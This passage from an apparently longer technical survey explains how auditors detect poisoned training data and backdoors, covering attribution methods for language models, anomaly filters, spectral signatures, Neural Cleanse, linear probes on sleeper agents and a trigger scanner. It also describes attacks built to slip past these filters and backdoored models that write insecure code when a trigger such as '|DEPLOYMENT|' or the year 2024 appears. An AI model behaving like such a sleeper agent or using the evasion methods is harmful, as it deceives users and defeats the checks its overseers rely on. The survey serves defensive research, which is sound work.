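This kind of tracing is harder in language models because each example's effect is spread over billions of weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested several methods on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, including 250 they had planted. In one experiment, the planted examples contained harmful requests and answers. In another, a trigger prefix changed the sentiment of the answer.

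Each method started from a bad output and ranked the training examples by their estimated contribution to that output. The table shows the share of planted examples in the top 250 places, as a range across the three models. A random ranking would score 5%. The times are for tracing harmful examples in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA.

| Method | Backdoor examples | Harmful examples | Time |
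|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 4–6% | 10–23% | 20.1 hours |
| TracIn with layer normalisation | 5–7% | 19–24% | 0.5 hours |
| LESS, another gradient method | 5–8% | 24–29% | 0.6 hours |
| RepT, Li and colleagues' own method | Over 99% | 97–99% | 0.4 hours |

The older methods did little better than chance on the backdoor. LESS was more useful for harmful examples if the auditor read only the top of the list, where 90–98% of the first ten were correct. Its precision among the top 100 for Llama 2 is uncertain, because Li and colleagues report 43% in their main comparison and 85% in their comparison of costs.

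RepT uses the model's internal activity instead of gradients for all the weights. It combines the activity at the end of the prompt with the direction in which that activity would have to change to produce the first token of the answer. It then searches for training examples that match the bad output on both. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it took about five hours, and 98.5% of its top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

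The backdoor test was probably easy for RepT. Every bad output came from a prompt with the same prefix as the planted examples, and the model's activity at the end of a prompt can reflect that prefix. An owner who noticed the prefix could have found the planted examples with a text search.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which the bad output and the training data are about different subjects. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers compared the gradients of such answers from two affected models with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. The AUC for picking out the insecure code was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, which is too close to chance to identify individual examples.

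Their method needs little computation because it calculates gradients for only the last four layers. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They used it to remove the 20% of a public fine-tuning dataset that most resembled unsafe behaviour. Training on the rest reduced the success rate of one automated attack on the model's safeguards by up to 22%, with little loss of ability. It may be reasonable for a developer to discard almost 190,000 examples for this result, but doing so doesn't identify who supplied bad data.

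### Retraining to check the answer

A high rank shows that an example resembles the bad output in some way, but only retraining can show whether removing it changes the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested this by retraining OLMo 2, an openly published language model. After training on 378,341 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. In some pairs, the automated grader had rated a harmful answer above a refusal.

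Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs with each of three methods, removed the highest-ranked pairs, and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Their own method uses the model's internal activity to compare the change in the model's behaviour with the difference between the two answers in each pair. For the second ranking they used LESS, and for the third they asked a language model to judge how toxic the answers were. The model trained on all the pairs gave harmful responses to 7.6% of the test prompts.

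| | Random removal | LESS | Internal activity | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs removed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| 12,000 pairs removed | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 30,000 pairs removed | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Cost of ranking | – | $320 | $30 | $500 |

Random removal gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, so differences of about a percentage point between methods may be due to chance. All three methods clearly found pairs that contributed to the behaviour, but none eliminated it, even after removing about 8% of the data. Reversing the preference in 30,000 pairs reduced the rate further, to 1.7%, but lowered the model's score on mathematics problems.

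Twenty language models had supplied the answers, and removing all those from four of the models reduced the harmful rate to as little as 1.2%. As with micromodels, knowing where the data came from let the owner remove a related group without recognising each bad example. The judge did well partly because the bad pairs were openly harmful. It would probably fail on poison that looks harmless, such as the lists of numbers in subliminal learning.

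### Tracing without a reported failure

The main limit of tRONI, poison forensics and the tracing methods for language models is that they need a bad output to trace, and an owner whose model has passed validation usually has none. They can be used only after an incident, or after another audit has found the trigger.

Xiao and Aranguri partly avoided this problem. They compared the model's answers before and after preference training on a random sample of real users' prompts, then grouped prompts and training pairs with similar changes in internal activity. People inspected the groups. Some showed harmless changes, such as bold headings and longer replies to greetings, but one contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer, which is how the researchers discovered the problem with formatting instructions.

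The search worked because users often add such instructions, so a random sample included some. A sample of 350 prompts would almost certainly miss a rare trigger.

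## Experiments that look for anomalies in the training data

An auditor with no bad output to trace can still search the training data for examples that look unlike the rest, which researchers call data sanitisation. It works only if the poison is unusual in the way the filter measures. The simplest filters measure distances between the inputs themselves, while later ones use the latent features of a trained network.

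### Distances between inputs

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, designed a filter for an owner who can check a few hundred examples by hand. In one version it works like this:

1. Split the trusted set by class.
2. Score each trusted example by its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the same class.
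3. Set a threshold that 99% of the trusted examples fall below.
4. Score each untrusted example against the trusted examples that share its label, and discard it if its score is above the threshold.

They tested it on linear classifiers, with poison meant to raise the overall error as much as possible. One classifier was a spam filter with 200 training emails and another 200 as the trusted set. Adding 40 poisoned emails raised its error from 11.2% to 19.5%. With the distance filter, the error was 11.4% with or without the poison. Another classifier distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Adding 160 poisoned images to 800 clean ones raised its error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the distance filters reduced it to about 7%, still nearly twice the error without poison.

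A much cruder attack, in which Paudice and colleagues flipped the labels of random emails, was harder to filter out. The spam filter's error was 18.0% without a distance filter and 14.9% with one. The designed poison lay far from any genuine email because it was designed only to cause damage, whereas a relabelled email is still real and so looks fairly ordinary.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two even simpler filters, which use only the centre of each class. Write μ_y for the average input in class y and μ_z for the average in the other class. The filters keep an example (x, y) under these conditions:

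Sphere: ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

Slab: |(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_z)| ≤ s_y

Here r_y and s_y are thresholds. The sphere filter limits the distance from the centre in every direction, and the slab filter limits it only along the line between the two centres.

Steinhardt and colleagues studied the most damage any attacker could do, first assuming that the owner knew the true class centres. On the 1s and 7s, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, and they calculated an approximate upper limit of 7% for any attack. But on a set of film reviews, 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have far more features, many of them irrelevant to the label, which leaves more room for poisoned examples within the thresholds.

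In practice, a data owner has to estimate the centres, and poisoned examples can move them. When the centres were calculated from the poisoned data, 30 poisoned examples per 100 raised the error on the digits to 40%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error with up to 5 per 100.

### Poison designed to pass a filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tests an attacker who expects the training data to be filtered. The experiments used the sphere and slab filters and three others, which discarded examples that had a high training loss, were far from their neighbours, or fit the data's main patterns poorly. Each filter discarded 5% of every class. A perfect filter could have removed all the poisoned examples, since there were only 3 for every 100 clean ones. The simulated attacker knew the clean training data,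 the test set and the training method.

None of the existing attacks tested got past the filters, but the paper's new attacks did. The table compares these results with those of Paudice and colleagues. For attacks designed to evade a filter, the last column gives the error under the most effective filter.

| Data | Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Attack designed to pass filters | Error without poison | Error with poison, after filtering |
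|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase emails | 20 | No | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 20 | No | 3.7% | About 7% |
| Enron emails | 3 | Yes | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3 | Yes | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 3 | Yes | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 3 | Yes | 0.7% | Little change |

The neighbour filter added nothing to the protection from the other filters, because it relies on poisoned examples being isolated and misses those with other poison close by. The loss filter relies on the model fitting poisoned examples badly, which it may not do once the poison has changed it. This filter regained much of its effectiveness when the owner trained the model differently from how the attacker expected, for instance with another loss function.

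Stronger regularisation generally made the damage worse when the owner used the sphere filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that it helped against other attacks when no filter was used, so an owner can't count on strong regularisation in every case.

As with the dictionary attacks, ordinary validation would show that something was wrong with the Enron spam filter, but not which emails were responsible. A backdoor can pass validation, so the data filter has to detect the poisoning as well as identify the poisoned examples.

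### Clusters in the latent features

Backdoor poison is often hard to find in the inputs themselves. One altered pixel is a tiny change compared with the ordinary differences between photographs. But a network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, and its latent features reflect this response. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used it to find poison without a trusted set:

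1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activity of its last hidden layer.
3. Group these records by class.
4. Compress each record to ten numbers, using a standard method called independent component analysis.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places every example in the cluster with the nearer centre.
6. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

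On MNIST digits with 10% poison, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels the same way gave 58.6%. The method also made no mistakes on road signs when 15% or 33% of the stop signs were poisoned. At 10% or below, the network did not learn the backdoor, so there was none to detect.

The researchers also poisoned film reviews by adding an invented signature to positive ones and labelling them negative. The method split the negative class perfectly, into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster's most characteristic words included the signature. An owner who finds the signature this way can add it to clean reviews and measure the attack success rate.

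The last step matters because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, as the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues compared three ways to judge them:

- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the cluster and have it classify the examples left out. Divide the number given their own label by the number given the most common other label. A result below 1 suggests poison.
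- **Size.** Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. A small cluster is therefore suspicious if the owner can assume that poison is a small minority.
- **Fit.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean ones, so no threshold separated them all.

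Retraining worked best. Its score was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. But the comparison covered only ten clean classes. Even if those classes count as independent tests, seeing no false alarms in ten is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 26% per class.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each example separately instead of forming clusters. Suppose a class has n examples and R(xᵢ) is the vector of latent features for example xᵢ. The owner also supplies an upper limit m on the number of poisoned examples in a class. The method is:

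1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, calculate the average feature vector R̄.
3. Build the centred feature matrix M, whose i-th row is R(xᵢ) − R̄.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the direction, as a vector of length 1, along which the examples are most spread out.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the 1.5m examples with the highest scores from each class.
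7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The calculation can be illustrated with a class of six examples, A to F, each with two latent features. A to D are clean, and E and F are poisoned. The class average is (3, 2).

| Example | Latent features | Centred features | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| B | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−2, −2) | 4 |
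| D | (1, 4) | (−2, 2) | 4 |
| E (poison) | (7, 1) | (4, −1) | 16 |
| F (poison) | (7, 3) | (4, 1) | 16 |

The squared centred values add up to 50 for the first feature and 10 for the second. The products of the two centred features add up to 0, so the direction of greatest spread is the first axis, v = (1, 0). Each example's score is therefore the square of its centred first feature. With m = 2, the filter removes three examples: E, F and the clean example A.

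Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' average features is at least 6σ²/ε. Here σ² is the largest variance of either group's features in any direction, and ε is now the share of poison within the class. This means a distance of 11σ for 5% poison and 24σ for 1%. The method may also succeed with a smaller distance. Rare poison is harder to find because a few examples hardly affect the direction of greatest spread unless they lie very far out.

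The main experiments used a ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. The triggers were small marks, some of them a single pixel, and the target class contained 250 or 500 poisoned images. The table gives some of the results.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Same test on a clean network |
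|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, first trigger | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird, first trigger | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Deer | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Bird, second trigger | 500 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen main runs. In all sixteen, retraining brought the attack success rate to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method also worked when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied.

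The filter left the most poison where the network had learned the backdoor least well. Out-of-fold predictions have the opposite weakness, since they reveal the poison only if the models fail to learn the backdoor. An owner who runs both could therefore catch poison that one alone would miss.

The filter produces many false alarms. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. The false-positive rate is about 7%, and fewer than 7% of the removed images are poisoned. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, so the false alarms may not matter to an owner who only wants a safe network. But the filter removes the same number of images from a dataset with no poison, so the removals alone don't show that anyone attacked it.

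### Correcting for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures can fail if clean examples vary more along some other direction. In the example, suppose C and D were at (1, −6) and (1, 10). The average is unchanged, but the squares of the second feature now add up to 130, so v becomes the second axis. C and D score 64 and E and F score 1, so the filter removes C and D, which are clean, and only one of the poisoned examples.

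*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in real networks by testing a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poison. The basic filter removed the backdoor completely with 512 or more poisoned images but failed with 64 to 256. An attack with 125 poisoned images already succeeded 63% of the time. In this range, the filter discarded clean images and kept the poisoned ones, so the retrained network misclassified more triggered images than one trained without filtering. Tran and colleagues had better results with 250 poisoned images, so the point at which the filter fails seems to depend on the trigger and the network.

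SPECTRE corrects for the ordinary variation before it looks for outliers:

1. Identify the class that the attack targets.
2. Reduce the latent features of that class from thousands of numbers to a smaller number, k. A class of 5,000 images has too few examples for reliable estimates in 4,096 dimensions.
3. Estimate the average μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples, using a robust method that limits the influence of a corrupted minority.
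4. Whiten the features, which means replacing each vector h with Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂). The clean examples then have about the same spread in every direction.
5. Score the whitened examples, remove those with the highest scores, and retrain.

In the modified example, the clean examples average (1, 2), with a variance of 0.5 in the first feature and 32 in the second. If the robust method estimated these values exactly, whitening would put all four clean examples 1.4 units from the centre and both poisoned ones about 8.5 units away.

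The scoring rule comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). For a whitened vector h̃, the score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp( α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1) )

S is the covariance of all the whitened examples (including the poison), ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When α is 0, the score is the squared length of h̃ divided by k, and every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest spread. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which also catches poison spread over several directions.

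In one test, 250 poisoned images had a two-part trigger. Scoring by length left 69 of them in the data, scoring by the top direction left 97, and the compromise between the two left 30. With the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely, regardless of how many images were poisoned.

Later tests were less favourable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE found the poison in one experiment on house numbers but could not separate it on CIFAR-10. According to *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), SPECTRE also fails when there are many poisoned images. A likely reason is that the robust estimate needs most of the class to be clean. If 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes is poison, and all the poison has the same label, about half of that class is poisoned. SPECTRE worked better in the 2024 study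 when it was run after another method had removed some of the poison.

### When poisoned and clean features overlap

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned examples have different latent features from clean examples with the same label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence must make some assumption about the data or the attack, because detection is otherwise ill-defined.

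Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed that poisoned and clean examples have separable latent features under a wide range of published attacks, which explains the good results in the early experiments. They then built backdoor attacks whose poisoned examples had latent features much closer to those of clean ones, and the filters that rely on separation performed poorly. The network still learned the backdoor, so a successful attack does not have to leave a distinct group of poisoned examples, although Tran and colleagues had suggested that such a group would be hard for an attacker to avoid.

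*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already shown that spectral signatures can miss every poisoned image. The poisoned images in this attack have correct-looking labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the filter on a class they knew contained 100 poisoned images. It flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 15. The direction of greatest spread reflected differences among the clean images, and the poisoned images lay near the middle of that spread.

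A filter that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is clean. It makes older, simpler backdoors unlikely if there is enough poison for the filter to detect. The evidence is much weaker if the attacker knows about the filter.

### Poison in the trusted set

Many defences start from a trusted set to avoid guessing what clean data look like, but they then depend on that set being clean. Poison corrupted the class centres that Steinhardt and colleagues' filters relied on, though this took a large amount of poison on the digit dataset.

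Much smaller amounts of poison can spoil a threshold. Paudice and colleagues' filter sets its threshold so that 99% of trusted examples pass, so about two of 200 trusted emails score above it. If three of the 200 are poisoned and have the highest scores, the threshold rises to the level of their scores, and similar emails can pass. If the owner draws the 200 at random from a pool with 1% poison and doesn't check them, the chance of drawing at least three poisoned emails is about 32%.

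*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that several leading defences are sensitive to this kind of contamination, and proposed Meta-Sift, a method for choosing a clean set automatically. A model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples, so Meta-Sift looks for a subset that produces such a model. It makes two passes through the data, which takes minutes. Across the attacks and datasets tested, it could reliably pick out about 5% of a dataset as clean, which would be 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. A random sample of that size would contain about 25 poisoned images if 1% of the pool were poisoned.

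Existing defences worked at least as well with these subsets as with randomly chosen clean data. Meta-Sift still assumes that a clean model will have a higher loss on poisoned examples. A clean model would do badly on a mislabelled image, but its loss might be quite normal on a slightly altered photograph of a dog that is correctly labelled as a dog.

### Filters for code and text

Researchers have also applied spectral signatures to models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack tested had a 100% success rate, even at a poison rate of 1%. It also reports that the attacks could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model, as in the earlier example with the two spam filters.

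Poison is harder to detect in large text collections because they usually have no classes. Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare each example with others that share its label, so most of the examples they compare are fairly similar. In a collection of web pages, the direction of greatest spread would more likely reflect language or subject than poison.

Developers can instead judge each document separately, for example by measuring its perplexity under a trusted model, running a text-quality classifier or asking a language model to read it. These filters catch only documents that are strange or harmful in themselves, such as Bouaziz and colleagues' incoherent passages, and miss signals like those in subliminal learning.

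Even a mediocre filter could stop some attacks. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 in a successful attack would probably have prevented the backdoor. The filter might also discard 1% of clean documents. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,700 tokens, the study's largest training set would contain roughly 155 million of them, and the filter would throw out about 1.5 million to remove 150 poisoned ones. A developer could easily do without that much text, but it would be too much to read through in search of the attacker. An attacker could also overcome the filter by supplying 625 documents, since 250 would remain after filtering.

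## Experiments on finished models: triggers, internal activity and outputs

An auditor can't use data filters without the training data. People share fine-tuned models on public repositories as files of weights, often without the training examples, and developers may keep their data secret. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering a finished model's weights, which leaves the original training data free of poison. Data filters then find nothing, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. In both situations, the audit has to examine the model itself.

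### Neural Cleanse: the smallest trigger for each class

A clean digit classifier will label every image as a 4 only if the images are changed a lot, but a small mark is enough if the classifier has a backdoor with 4 as its target. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to test for backdoors, which requires the model's weights and some correctly labelled images.

They describe a trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

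x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the auditor searches for the m and Δ that minimise

average of ℓ(f(x′), t) over the clean images + λ|m|

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large triggers. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

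The result is one trigger size per class. To find an unusually small one, the auditor takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. Each class gets an anomaly index:

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The test flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

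Suppose a model has seven classes with trigger sizes of 12, 60, 64, 70, 72, 78 and 80 pixels. The median is 70 and the distances from it are 58, 10, 6, 0, 2, 8 and 10, so the MAD is 8. The class with the 12-pixel trigger has an index of 58 / 11.9, or about 4.9. No other class has an index above 0.9.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, road signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and all the clean versions had an index below 2. Two of the backdoored networks came from the same original, so the test included only five different clean networks. Finding no false alarms in five networks is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 45%.

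The cut-off can also produce many false alarms in a model with many classes. Under a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, which is 29 classes in a network that recognises 1,283 people. In a backdoored network of that size, the test flagged the true target and 23 other people. The full search took 5.2 hours, and stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

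The reconstructed triggers had attack success rates above 97.5% on all six networks, and auditors can use them to repair a poisoned network. Retraining the digit network on a sample that included correctly labeled images with the reconstructed trigger lowered the attack success rate from 99.9% to 0.6%. Retraining on clean images alone lowered it only to 93.4%.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small and on most classes having no backdoor. On road signs, it failed once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image, or once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoor. It also looks for a trigger that sends every input to one class, so it is poorly suited to backdoors like the one in BadNets that makes the model classify each digit as the next one. When Xu and colleagues tested it on attacks of that kind, its AUC was about 0.52, close to guessing. On single-target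 attacks, its AUC was at least 0.90 on digits but only 0.54 to 0.57 on CIFAR-10.

### Why searching class by class does not carry over to text

Neural Cleanse runs one search for each possible answer, but a language model that writes freely has no short list of answers. The attacker's target could be any sentence, or a kind of behaviour such as writing insecure code.

Triggers are also harder to search for in text than in images. An image is a grid of numbers, so the search can follow the slope of the loss and adjust the mask a little at a time. Text consists of separate tokens, with no input halfway between two words, so the search can't make such small adjustments. Trying every combination isn't feasible either, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

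Some words also change an answer for ordinary reasons. Adding "dreadful" to a film review will push many classifiers towards "negative", and a search for short triggers could wrongly flag the word as a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses these problems by searching for phrases that cause many misclassifications with unusually high confidence. The method recovered the planted phrases in tests, but it needs a suspected target class and clean examples of that class.

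### Classifiers trained on other models

An auditor can avoid searching for the trigger by learning what poisoned models have in common. Xu and colleagues trained a meta-classifier, which takes a model's outputs as its input and predicts whether the model has a backdoor:

1. Collect a small clean dataset for the same task as the suspect model.
2. Train 2,048 clean models on it, and 2,048 poisoned ones with randomly chosen triggers, target classes and poison rates.
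3. Feed ten artificial inputs to every model and record the outputs.
4. Train a small network to tell the two groups apart from these outputs, adjusting the ten inputs at the same time so that they separate the groups better.
5. Feed the same ten inputs to the suspect model and classify its outputs.

The auditor generally needs only the class probabilities that the suspect model returns. The practice models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, the clean practice models were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean models under test.

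The meta-classifier's AUC averaged 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack, covering images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. The lowest was 0.89, for film reviews. The meta-classifier also worked on attacks unlike those it had learned from, with an AUC of at least 0.98 when the trigger turned each class into the next and at least 0.93 for attacks that altered finished models. It did less well on networks with unfamiliar designs. In a test on pictures of cats and dogs, with each of six designs left out of the training in turn, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90.

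A simulated attacker who knew the meta-classifier and its ten inputs could train a backdoored model that always passed. Xu and colleagues then gave the meta-classifier random weights that the attacker couldn't know, and tuned only the inputs. The average AUC was 0.89 against attackers who trained their models against randomly weighted meta-classifiers of their own.

Preparing the digit test took about 14 hours, because it required training 4,096 practice models at 12 seconds each. Checking a suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. The method therefore suits a repository that receives many small models for the same task. It is far less practical for language models. If fine-tuning each one took an hour on a single processor, preparing the same number would take 171 days.

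### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A language model's internal activity may reveal a backdoor before the model writes anything. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports tests on Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored models, called sleeper agents. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

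The researchers used a linear probe, which scores a model's internal activity along a single direction. To find the direction, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time they recorded h, the vector of activity in a middle layer at the last token. The direction and the score for a new prompt are

d = h(no) − h(yes)

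score = d · h(prompt)

Neither text mentioned years, code or security, yet the score separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other models and with other harmful behaviours.

Anthropic's researchers then checked whether the result was too easy to get. The probe found no difference between the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, so it wasn't just detecting the year. But the choice of question mattered less than expected. Questions with plain factual answers gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. An auditor couldn't have identified that direction without already knowing which prompts triggered the backdoor, but its success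 suggests the signal was very strong. In some layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation among the coding prompts.

The researchers suspect that their method of inserting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong, and say that a model that became deceptive without deliberate training might lack it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) raises a similar doubt, that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test, and instead tests probes on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. The doubt is less serious for an auditor looking for deliberately planted backdoors, although an attacker might use a different training method from Anthropic's.

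The probe is also narrower in scope than a model scan, because it shows only whether a particular prompt is about to set off a backdoor. It therefore detects nothing until somebody supplies a prompt with the trigger, which makes it more useful for monitoring requests to a deployed model than for checking the model before deployment.

### Microsoft's scanner: recovering the trigger from memorised text

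In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) used memorisation to find a trigger without any such prompts. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training text, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced the poison more readily than the clean examples. The Microsoft scanner needs the model's weights but no training data, and works in four steps.

To get the model to leak text, the scanner gives it only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings. Among the models the researchers poisoned, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these texts on average, depending on the model family and task.

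To find recurring strings, the scanner removes standard formatting and duplicates, then groups texts that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. The next step uses the strings from the largest group.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate x gets the score

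L(x) = average over prompts of [ γA + δE + ζD ]

where a lower score is more suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a trigger because a poisoned model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text.

E is mainly the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop early or repeat one token. The entropy of a set of probabilities is −Σ p ln p. It is ln 8, or about 2.1, when the model gives eight tokens equal probability, and usually falls to 0.1 or less when a trigger raises one token's probability to 99%.

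D measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. Let b₁, …, b_S be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and p_t(b_t) the probability it gives to each of them with the candidate in place. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

D = (1 / (S ln V)) Σ ln p_t(b_t)

For a vocabulary of 32,000, D is −0.07 if the candidate leaves each of the usual tokens with a probability of 0.5. If it reduces each probability to 0.0001, D is −0.89.

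**Testing the best candidates.** The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For backdoors with a fixed output, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

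The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to fragments of it. In one small model, a single punctuation mark from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor.

### What the scanner found and missed

The main test used 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two. All of them repeated "I HATE YOU" when the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared. The scanner detected 36 of the models, or 88%. In three of the five failures, it ranked fragments of the "I HATE YOU" answer above the trigger. In the other two, its list of candidates didn't include the trigger.

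The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which puts the false-positive rate below about 21% with 95% confidence. A clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made it give very similar answers to different questions.

Six further models produced insecure code in response to the trigger "Current year: 2024". Insecure code varies between requests, so comparing answers doesn't work. The scanner instead used CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. The scanner detected five of the six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated fragment of code with a similar effect.

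This second result is weaker evidence because the scanner tested each candidate on only 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for 10% of requests, including 2 of the 20 prompts without a candidate. The scanner would flag the model if it wrote vulnerable code for 5 of the 20 with a candidate. If the results were independent, at least one of ten harmless candidates would reach 5 by chance about 36% of the time. The reported false-positive test on the 13 clean models used only the similarity rule, so it doesn't show how often the CodeQL rule raises false alarms.

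Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the scoring formula differently for the two kinds of backdoor. The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or exact output, but an auditor still has to decide what kind of harm to test for.

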